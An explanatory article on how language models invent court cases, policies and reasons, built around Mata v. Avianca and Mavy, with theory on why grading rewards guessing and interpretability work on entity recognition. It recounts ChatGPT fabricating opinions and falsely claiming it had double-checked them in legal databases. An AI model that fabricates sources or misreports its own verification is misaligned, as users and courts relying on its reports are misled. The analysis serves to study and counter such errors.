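# Hallucinated precedents: how language models invent past cases, policies and reasons, and how to check them

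## What a hallucinated precedent is

A hallucinated precedent is a past case, policy or reason that a language model presents as real although no source supports it. Language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, generate text from statistical patterns in their training data. The term covers a ruling that no court issued, a refund rule that a company never adopted, and an explanation for a past decision that nobody gave at the time. Most of the evidence comes from law, because lawyers cite earlier decisions by name and page, so other people can look them up.

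The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in the federal trial court in Manhattan. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyers wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled", this limit. One of them, Steven Schwartz, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. The judge, Castel (2023), wrote in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that Schwartz used ChatGPT believing it was a kind of "super search engine".

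His first prompt asked for an argument that bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and the answer contained no case law. He then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" (a holding is the legal point that a court decided) and "show me more cases". ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting filing in March 2023 without reading any of the cases in it. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. The court could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. His submission in April included excerpts that ChatGPT had generated.

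The invented opinions looked real at a glance. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* carried the citation 925 F.3d 1339, which means page 1339 in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, where federal appeals decisions appear. It also had a docket number and a panel of three real judges, though one of them sits on a different appeals court. The docket number belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and the cited page belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*. The opinion begins with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese, but then switches to Anish Varghese, who could not board an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Judge Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". Another of the opinions, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

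Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large commercial legal databases. The reply included the words "Upon double-checking", but Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, pointed out that the chatbot had no way to double-check anything. People who are asked "are you sure?" often answer that they checked, so a language model is likely to generate a similar answer. Schwartz first told the court that the exchange had misled him, and later that it had confirmed a suspicion he already had. This change in his account counted against him.

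In June 2023 Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named on a false opinion, enclosing the opinion. He based his finding of bad faith largely on what the lawyers did after Avianca's warning, and wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had owned up in March or April. False citations are also hard to remove from a case file. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and the firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases in their own table of authorities, then caught and corrected the mistake themselves.

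### How a language model writes a citation

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the user's question and the answer so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process never checks a list of decided cases. NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls false output "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". The models approximate the statistical distribution of their training data, and a sentence can fit that distribution well and still be false. For example, a page number is an obvious continuation of "China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d", but a wrong number reads as smoothly as the right one.

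Parametric memory is what a model can reproduce from its weights alone. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A model may correctly reproduce the name and citation of a landmark decision because thousands of documents discuss it, while an obscure decision may leave almost no trace in the weights. In either case, the weights contain no collection of opinions for the model to look up. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, note that language models produce fluent text "without metadata or verification of origins". When the training data or the weights lack a fact, the model still generates something plausible in its place. They add that prompts with a built-in assumption make confident false answers more likely. Schwartz's requests for cases that had allowed tolling were prompts of this type.

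A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches a document store, such as a database of court opinions or a company's policy manual, and adds the passages it finds to the model's input alongside the question. This helps because the user has a source to open. But the model still generates its answer token by token, drawing partly on its parametric memory, so the answer can depart from the retrieved passages. A RAG tool that searched a genuine case database would probably have spared Schwartz most of the invented opinions, but it could still have given him a real opinion with an invented holding.

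### Five kinds of citation error

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson of Princeton University sorted the errors that courts had discussed into five kinds in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), as the basis for a benchmark of citation-checking software. The third kind involves the pincite, which is the exact page or paragraph cited within a record.

| Kind of error | What is wrong | Example from a filing |
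|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No real case matches the citation | In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" |
| Case name mismatch | The name belongs to one case and the reference to another | In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Incorrect pincite | The case is right, but the cited page does not support the quotation or claim | In *SASC v. School Supply Connection*, a lawyer gave no page at all, and the court warned him to supply one in future |
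| Verbatim misquote | The quoted words do not appear in the case | In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive*, the plaintiff quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' power "to police themselves"; the sentence is not in the decision |
| Content misrepresentation | The case is real but does not support the proposition | In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* on how precisely a plaintiff must identify defamatory words, a subject the opinion does not address |

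The pincite example is weaker than the rest because the lawyer omitted the page number rather than getting it wrong. Liu and colleagues created a clearer example by altering a genuine brief, changing "830 F.3d at 514" to "at 511". A misquotation can also be easy to accept when its substance is roughly right, as with the one from *Chambers*. That decision does concern a court's inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process, and Castel relied on it for that in *Mata*.

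One citation can contain several of these errors, and one document nearly all of them. The fake *Varghese* opinion cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, the name of a real Supreme Court decision, with a reference that leads to a different case. It attributes a quotation to *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a real decision that doesn't contain it. It also cites *In re Rimstat* on bankruptcy stays, with the correct name and page, although *Rimstat* is about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct. Schwartz told the court that he had authenticated two of ChatGPT's cases in his firm's research service. But of the real authorities in the March filing, Castel found only one that supported the point it was cited for, and a second that did so in part.

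A bad citation does not prove that a language model wrote it. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, mentions a brief from before language models were widely used that placed *Vela v. City of Houston* in volume 216 of the reporter instead of volume 276. Charlotin's public database of court decisions on AI-invented material includes a Missouri case in which the judge at first did not believe that typing mistakes explained the errors, but later accepted a technical audit that pointed to a human source.

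### The same errors in policies and reasons

Outside law, three broader terms are more useful. A phantom record is a hallucinated precedent whose cited record does not exist, such as "Graham v. Nyquist". A composite record is a false record made from parts of real ones. *Varghese* is both, since no such opinion exists but its judges, docket number and reporter volume are all real. Composites deserve their own name because they can pass a partial check. Anyone who looked up the supposed author of *Varghese* would find a judge of that name on that court. A misgrounded citation points to a real record that does not support the claim attached to it. Grounding is the support that an identifiable source gives to a statement. Citations with wrong pages, misquotations or misrepresented holdings are all misgrounded.

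The terms also apply fairly well to written rules. Charlotin records that in November 2025 a tribunal in British Columbia found that a party had relied on a phantom statute, the nonexistent "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act." In the same month a federal court in California found that a lawyer had misquoted a real section of the state's civil code. Similarly, a support chatbot may cite a refund policy that the company never wrote, or cite the real policy for a refund that it does not grant. Charlotin's database has a further label, outdated advice, for reliance on repealed statutes and overturned decisions. The five-part taxonomy does not cover that error, which may matter more for policies than for cases, since a company can replace a policy page overnight and leave the old text in the document store.

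Invented reasons are harder to classify. Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant why the firm dropped a supplier, and it answers that the board rejected the supplier over data security at its March meeting. If the board held no March meeting, the record is a phantom. If the minutes give price as the reason, the citation is misgrounded. If the minutes note the decision but give no reason, the answer could be true, but it is still a hallucinated precedent because the model presented the reason as on record when no record contains it. Models also generate reasons for their own answers. NIST warns of "confabulated logic or citations" that appear to justify an output and so lead people to trust it too much.

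### Hallucination, confabulation and lying

NIST's choice of "confabulation" as its official term reflects a dispute over the word "hallucination". In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the production of a false memory without intent to deceive, but concede that fewer people know the word. NIST also notes complaints that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human traits to software. *Confabulation* (2024) describes both "hallucination" and "confabulation" as anthropomorphic analogies from psychiatry and observes that researchers often use them interchangeably.

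A more practical difficulty is that "confabulation" has conflicting technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) defines it as an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that sets the software's random choices. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines it as nearly the opposite, an answer that stays wrong whatever anyone changes while the model is running. When Willison asked ChatGPT to summarize *Varghese*, the same prompt sometimes produced a realistic false summary and sometimes an apology for finding no information. The false summary is a confabulation under the 2024 definition but not the 2026 one.

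Lying is a different matter under any of these definitions. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reserves the word for cases where the model has the true answer and an instruction or incentive leads it to give a false one. On simple factual questions its two measures are

$$P(\text{hallucination}) = 1 - P(\text{truth}), \qquad P(\text{lying}) = 1 - P(\text{truth} \mid \text{lying intent}).$$

The first is the overall chance of a wrong answer, and the second is the chance of a wrong answer given an intent to lie. Willison called ChatGPT's assurance about the legal databases a "flat out lie", but he explained it as the model continuing the conversation in a statistically likely way, which involves no intent to lie. In *Mata*, a clear lie came from LoDuca, who asked the court for more time because he was on vacation. Castel found that he knew this was false.

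### What a checker has to establish

Anyone who relies on a citation, whatever produced it, needs to make two checks. The existence check is looking up whether the record exists under the name and reference given. Liu and colleagues note that a database lookup can expose both non-existent citations and name mismatches. The support check is whether the record supports the claim. It requires the text of the record, as does detecting wrong pincites, misquotations and misrepresented content. Passing the existence check is little evidence that the record supports the claim. When Liu and colleagues went through 300 statements of holdings that older language models had written from a case's citation and year, they could confirm only 42 as free of hallucination.

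Free databases lack some real opinions, so a failed lookup does not prove that a case was invented. When Schwartz could not find the full text of *Varghese*, he supposed that it might be unpublished or hard to access. That was a poor guess for a case with a Federal Reporter citation. The court that had supposedly issued the opinion could settle the matter, and its clerk confirmed that the ruling was not authentic and that nobody named Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010.

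## Why training leads models to guess at rare records

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. The resulting base model fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible guesses. In post-training, developers use example answers and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. This stage could remove the tendency to guess, but the usual way of grading models rewards guessing.

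### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) start by distinguishing predicting text well from writing true text. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A good predictor should expect "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write sentences like this. But if the same model writes such sentences by choosing likely words, nearly all of them will be false.

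The argument depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probability and actual frequency. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala extend this to writing by calling a model calibrated if it generates a type of claim about as often as that type occurs in natural text. A model calibrated in this sense may still be unable to tell a user how sure it is.

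An arbitrary fact is one that no rule can settle, such as what a stranger ate last Tuesday. By contrast, anyone who knows arithmetic can work out that 572 is less than 120,523. The page on which a court decision begins is mostly arbitrary, so a model that never saw it has to guess or abstain (decline to answer).

How often will a model need a fact that its training data lacked? Alan Turing devised an estimate for this type of problem: take the share of observations so far that occurred exactly once. If 30 of the first 100 facts in a random sample appeared once, then the next fact has about a 30% chance of being new. A fact that appears exactly once in the training data is a singleton. In simplified form, Kalai and Vempala's result is

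$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \text{share of singletons} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small corrections}.$$

A calibrated model has to assign some probability to facts missing from its training data, because natural text contains such facts. The data doesn't show which of the many plausible candidates are true, so most of that probability goes to false ones. The model's errors are mainly about these unseen facts. The share of singletons, facts that appear exactly once in the training data, estimates how often unseen facts come up. The result holds even if every training document is true, but it assumes that no unseen claim is far more likely to be true than the average unseen claim.

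### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived this result from a more general one that also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. They argue that a model that writes only valid statements could also sort valid statements from errors, so writing only valid statements must be at least as hard as sorting them from errors. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and a revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

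Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of plausible statements that are valid and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible statements that are errors, with sizes $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors. The model has its own distribution $\hat{p}$, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability that $\hat{p}$ gives to $\mathcal{E}$.

Now set a yes-or-no test: "is this statement valid?" Half of the test items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random from $\mathcal{E}$. To turn the model into a classifier, answer "valid" whenever the model gives the statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

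$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})|$, measures miscalibration. Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of statements above the threshold, and $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model writes them and how often they appear in the training text.

The proof considers the two mistakes that the classifier can make. If it accepts an error, the model writes that error with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, while the test contains it with probability only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$. Accepted errors therefore make up at least twice as large a share of the model's output as of the test. If the classifier rejects valid statements, the model gives each of them a probability of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ or less. A calibrated model writes statements at or below that threshold about as often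 as they appear in the training text. The valid ones can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that probability, so the rest must go to errors.

Both corrections are usually small. For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so errors greatly outnumber valid statements. $\delta$ is usually small because if a base model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and pretraining tends to make such improvements.

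The bound explains why models spell well and still invent dates. Spelling follows patterns, so a classifier can learn it and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is low. For a date absent from the data, the classifier can do no better than chance, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is near 1/2 and the model's error rate on such dates is near 1 unless it abstains.

### A worked example for case law

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question $c$ has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list, and that the training data contains $N$ questions with their answers. The singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by $N$. Let $m$ be the number of wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. With probability of at least 99%,

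$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

They also prove that some calibrated algorithm has an error rate at most slightly above $\text{sr}$, so this lower bound could not be much higher.

Suppose a corpus contains 10 million statements of the form "case X is in volume Y", with 1,000 possible volumes, and 30% of these statements are the only mention of their case. The 30% is illustrative, not measured from real case law. Then $\text{sr} = 0.30$, the term for wrong answers is $2/999 \approx 0.002$, and the term for sample size is about 0.042. A perfectly calibrated base model ($\delta = 0$) would give a wrong volume for at least about 26% of questions.

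The result changes a great deal if the 30% refers to cases instead of mentions. If 300,000 of a million cases appear once and the other 700,000 appear ten times each, the corpus has 7.3 million mentions and a singleton rate of only 4.1%. Subtracting the corrections, which total about 5%, makes the lower bound negative, so it gives no information. With the same proportions and a corpus 100 times larger, the lower bound would be about 3%.

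The example also assumes that people ask about each case as often as the corpus mentions it, so a lawyer who mostly asks about obscure trial-court orders should expect more errors. Another assumption is that volume numbers follow no pattern, although publishers number volumes roughly in date order. If a model could use the year to narrow the choice to five volumes, the correction for wrong answers would be $2/4 = 0.5$, and the bound would no longer guarantee any errors. The model could still be wrong often, since a random pick from the five fails 80% of the time.

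Both papers concede that the singleton bound explains invented references poorly. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and other people cite them, so most references should appear several times in a large corpus. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for models to invent them and suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version, also attribute them to poor models, noting that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. A leading appeals decision is probably repeated often, like a well-cited article, while an order that nobody cited again is closer to the obituary they give as an example of a singleton. However, developers remove duplicate documents from training data, which may turn some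 repeated facts into singletons.

The singleton bound doesn't cover the request that produced *Varghese* either, because it assumes that every question has a correct answer, and there may have been no decision of the kind Schwartz wanted.

### Why the bound does not make errors inevitable

The bound applies to base models, and a model can avoid it by abstaining often enough. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in their sense ($\delta$ is large) because it abstains far more often than ordinary text does. Adding "I don't know" answers to the pretraining data would not have the same effect, since a calibrated base model abstains only about as often as its data does. Post-training can make a model less calibrated,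 so its abstention rate may no longer match the data's. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning (training by rewards) and less so afterwards.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable for any model. Its proof uses diagonalization, which pairs each possible model with a different input and defines the truth to differ from that model's output on that input. This shows only that every model is wrong at least once when the truth is constructed this way. It gives no error rate for questions about court decisions, and it counts "I don't know" as a wrong output. The paper also argues that learning arbitrary facts takes impractically many examples. That is closer to the singleton argument, and a model could still abstain.

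Abstaining reduces a model's breadth, the range of valid things it can produce. A model that cites only 50 famous cases may never invent one, but it isn't much use for research. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that, for many collections of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range. This suggests that a developer could get more breadth by accepting more errors.

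Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, studied this trade-off in an abstract game. An adversary secretly chooses a "language", meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known collection. At each step, the adversary reveals a new string from the language, and an algorithm must output a string that the adversary hasn't revealed. The output is correct if it belongs to the language. The hallucination rate $\beta$ is an upper limit on the long-run share of wrong outputs, and the breadth $\alpha$ is the share of the language that the algorithm eventually produces.

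One of their constructions shows how errors can continue forever while becoming rare. It uses an infinite tree that splits in two at every node, with one string at the root, two at each node on the next level, three on the level below, and so on. A language consists of all the strings along one path down the tree. Once the adversary reveals a string from a node, the algorithm can safely output the node's other strings. When the adversary has used up the node, the algorithm must guess, and the adversary can always take the branch that makes the guess wrong. Since nodes hold more strings at each level, the number of guesses in $t$ steps grows only like $\sqrt{t}$, and the hallucination rate falls to zero.

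The main result on breadth from Panigrahi and colleagues covers any breadth $\alpha$ from 0 to 1/2 and any hallucination rate $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1. For each such pair, they construct a collection that an algorithm can generate with that breadth and hallucination rate. No algorithm can achieve more breadth on that collection, however many errors it makes, and none can achieve a lower error rate, however low its breadth. They leave open whether other collections exist where a higher error rate does increase breadth. So their work is not evidence that a legal tool must invent cases to cover more real ones, but it doesn't rule out a trade-off in practice. The game assumes a worst-case adversary and requires an output at every step, while a real tool can report that it found nothing.

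### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guesses

Abstaining avoids the bound, yet assistants still guess after post-training. Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability $q$ of being right, guessing earns $q$ points on average. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever $q$ is above zero, even for a volume number with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right.

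A review of ten influential benchmarks found that nine give essentially no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 points to a fair reply with some hallucinations and 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help, so "I don't know" may score lower than a partly invented answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same pattern in four other well-known tests, including HumanEval for programming and GSM8K for school mathematics.

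OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations affect hallucination indirectly, by influencing which models and training methods developers keep. Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how this selection can go wrong. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on it without mentioning any penalty. The last two columns of the table show the models' scores with penalties applied, in points per 100 questions.

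| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −670.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −171.2 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. For someone who needs a court citation, GPT-5-mini is clearly the better choice. But both score below zero with either penalty, so a program that always abstained would score higher.

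### Charging for errors

The proposed remedy is to tell the model in the prompt how much an error costs. For a confidence threshold $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. An answer with probability $q$ of being right then has the expected score

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$.

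With $t = 0.5$, an error costs 1 point. A model that is 60% likely to be right about a citation expects $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ points and should answer. With $t = 0.9$, an error costs 9 points, and the same answer has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 9 = -3$, so the model should abstain. At 95% it should answer again, for an expected 0.5 points. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for $t = 0.75$ as 2 points, but the formula gives 3, as in the *Nature* version.)

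Some exams, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in each question and to build it into the benchmarks that developers already compete on. Unless the prompt states the penalty, a model has no basis for choosing between abstaining and giving an answer that is 60% likely to be right. With that information, one model can do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

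For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested how grading would affect a developer's choices. They added a safeguard to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 that makes the model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard cut errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would leave it out. When the researchers stated in the prompt that a wrong answer would lose as many points as a correct one would gain, the safeguard raised every model's score. GPT-5 went from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

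This is good evidence that the scoring rule would stop penalizing a useful safeguard, but nobody retrained a model in the experiment, so it doesn't show that models trained under the rule would hallucinate less. Stating the penalty in the prompt also didn't stop models without the safeguard from answering far too often given that penalty. When each error lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero.

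### Would better grading be enough?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that the incentive account is fundamentally wrong. They say that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can only continue text. Its probabilities measure how well a continuation fits patterns in the training data, and it has no internal sign that a fact is missing. On this view, even "I don't know" is another learned phrase, and rewards can't teach a model when to use it. They propose their own "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and forces the system to abstain if the check fails. They report that it blocked every false answer in their tests.

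The SimpleQA results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of this claim. When prompted to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini attempted 98.5% of the questions and got 22% of those right. Without that instruction, it attempted only 36.8% and got 43% of those right. If its abstentions had been unrelated to whether it would have answered correctly, its accuracy on attempted questions should have stayed near 22%. So the model has some usable signal of its own uncertainty, but the signal is weak, since more than half of the answers it gave without the instruction were wrong.

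Ackermann and Emanuilov make a stronger case when they recommend an external check. A suitable database exists for at least part of case law, and looking up a citation is more reliable than asking a model how confident it is. This is compatible with the theory they criticize, whose example of a program that never hallucinates also relies on a database. Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess over admitting that the search found no suitable record.

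*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides direct evidence on training. The experiment used reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers and gave the model partial credit for "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the credit controlled the balance between answering more questions and making fewer errors. This supports the view that incentives matter, but the experiment changed the training reward itself. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out that reforming a benchmark changes training directly only where developers also train on that benchmark. Elsewhere, the effect depends on developers choosing models by the new scores.

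Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely put a confidence threshold in their prompts. A lawyer who asks for a case on tolling is unlikely to mention that a false citation could cost her $5,000, so the developer has to decide how cautious the model should be when users don't state the stakes.

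## How a familiar name becomes a complete false record

A model that guesses at a citation has to guess several details in turn, including the parties, the docket number, the judge and the date. A brief filed in Arizona in May 2025 contained three invented cases in which all of these details looked right. The brief was part of Argelia Mavy's appeal against a decision of the Social Security Administration, the US agency that pays disability benefits. In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration* (2025), Magistrate Judge Alison Bachus of the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona checked all 19 citations in the brief. Only five to seven led to a real case that contained the quotation or broadly supported the point.

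The three invented cases were *Hobbs v. Commissioner*, *Brown v. Colvin* and *Wofford v. Berryhill*. Their docket numbers ended in the initials of Michael Liburdi, John Boyle and Douglas Rayes, all real judges of the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona. When the court searched for the cases, it found real ones with the same names from other places, but none from Arizona. Each citation was therefore both a phantom record and a composite of real details.

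Bachus made no finding that anyone had used AI, and nobody has identified a tool. Mavy's lawyer, Maren Bam, had a contract writer draft the brief, and that writer had acknowledged the firm's warning about AI-generated citations. Bam's list of corrections describes the three cases as "likely fabricated by artificial intelligence". The government's lawyers had not pointed out any of the three cases in their response. Bachus struck the brief from the record, removed Bam from the case and ordered her to write to the three judges. If a language model wrote these citations, the way such models generate text explains the citations' form well.

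### One citation, part by part

The brief claims that the District of Arizona "has repeatedly recognized" that if a claimant has moderate difficulty with concentration or pace, the agency's assessment of the work she can still do must reflect it. "Repeatedly" implies at least two Arizona cases. The first is *Brown v. Colvin*, and the table shows the parts of its citation in order.

| Text | Meaning | Why it fits what came before |
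|---|---|---|
| Brown | The claimant's surname | It is a common surname, and real cases called *Brown v. Colvin* exist |
| v. Colvin | Carolyn Colvin, acting head of the agency from 2013 to early 2017 | Claimants sue the head of the agency |
| No. CV-14-02335 | A civil case filed in 2014 | The year falls within Colvin's term, and any five digits look plausible |
| PHX-JZB | The Phoenix division and Judge John Z. Boyle | Arizona docket numbers end in a division and a judge's initials |
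| 2016 WL 11247214 | The decision's number on Westlaw | Two years is a believable wait for a decision |
| at \*6 | The page on Westlaw | A low page number suits a trial court's opinion |
| (D. Ariz. Jan. 22, 2016) | The court and date | They match the division and year already given |

The brief then states that the court sent the case back because the agency had found a moderate impairment but had only restricted the claimant to "simple, repetitive tasks". This is almost exactly the holding required to support the previous sentence in the brief.

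If $q$ is the text before the citation and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the citation's tokens, the probability that a model writes the whole citation is

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid q) \;=\; \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid q, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

None of these factors is the probability that the case exists, so the parts can fit together well without matching any record.

A model has the least information to help it predict the Westlaw number. Westlaw seems to number documents roughly in the order in which it adds them. Two real decisions that Bachus cites, from May 9 and July 23, 2025, have the numbers 1361765 and 2086116, so Westlaw used about 9,700 numbers a day between them. At that rate, there are about 3.5 million possible numbers for a year, and the model has to pick one before it writes the month and day. The number for *Brown* looks far too high for January, but that doesn't prove it was invented,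 because Bachus also cites a real Arizona decision from April 2022 with the number 19575806.

Some of the brief's errors about real cases look like the same process in a model that had memorized a little more about those cases. Its quotation from *Garrison v. Colvin* is accurate up to an ellipsis, then ends in words that do not appear in the decision. It quotes *Brink v. Commissioner* as discussing "simple, repetitive tasks", where the court wrote "simple, repetitive work". The reference for *Barrett v. Astrue* leads to the right case, but the brief places it in the Ninth Circuit, like all its other appeals decisions, instead of the Tenth. It also attributes to *Barrett* a holding about obesity, which the decision never mentions. A careless person could have made the *Brink* mistake, but carelessness is a less likely explanation for the invented holding.

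A model may also choose some parts of a record before it writes them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. In about half of the rhyming couplets they examined, they found internal activity for the rhyming word before the model began the line that ended in it. A model writing a brief might similarly represent the holding it needs before it writes "Brown". This would make the citation more coherent, but the model still wouldn't have checked whether the case exists.

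### Directions for known and unknown names

The model could have abstained instead of writing a case name. To find out why a model answers or abstains, researchers have studied how it processes names. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues worked mainly with the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

At every token, each layer of a model produces a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that approximate a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

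$$x \;\approx\; b + \sum_j a_j d_j.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is a direction, and $a_j$ is how strongly that direction is active. For most directions, $a_j$ is zero. Some directions correspond to properties that people can recognize.

The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Gemma for facts about each one. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the cases in between. These labels are imperfect, since a model can correctly guess a fact about a player it has no information on.

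For each direction, they then compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names. They looked for directions that separated the two groups well even on each direction's weakest entity type. This gave one direction for known entities and one for unknown entities, both in the middle layers. The unknown direction was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", both slightly altered versions of famous names.

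To test whether these directions affect answers, the researchers asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities. While it processed each question, they added a multiple of one direction to the hidden state,

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d,$$

at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The push was large, about twice the size of the hidden state itself. For comparison, they repeated the test with ten random directions from the dictionary.

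In the 2-billion-parameter model, adding the unknown direction produced refusals almost every time, and could make the model refuse even a question about a famous basketball player. Altering the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the unknown direction made refusals much rarer. Adding the known direction reduced refusals only slightly, though it did make the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, when the unaltered model had declined to answer. The evidence that a sign of unfamiliarity causes refusals is therefore stronger than the evidence that a sign of familiarity causes inventions. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

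The two directions also changed how the model retrieved facts. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens, and some copy facts about an entity from its name to where the answer begins. The unknown direction reduced these heads' attention to the name, and the known direction increased it. Stronger attention to an invented name can't retrieve a true fact, because the model has none stored.

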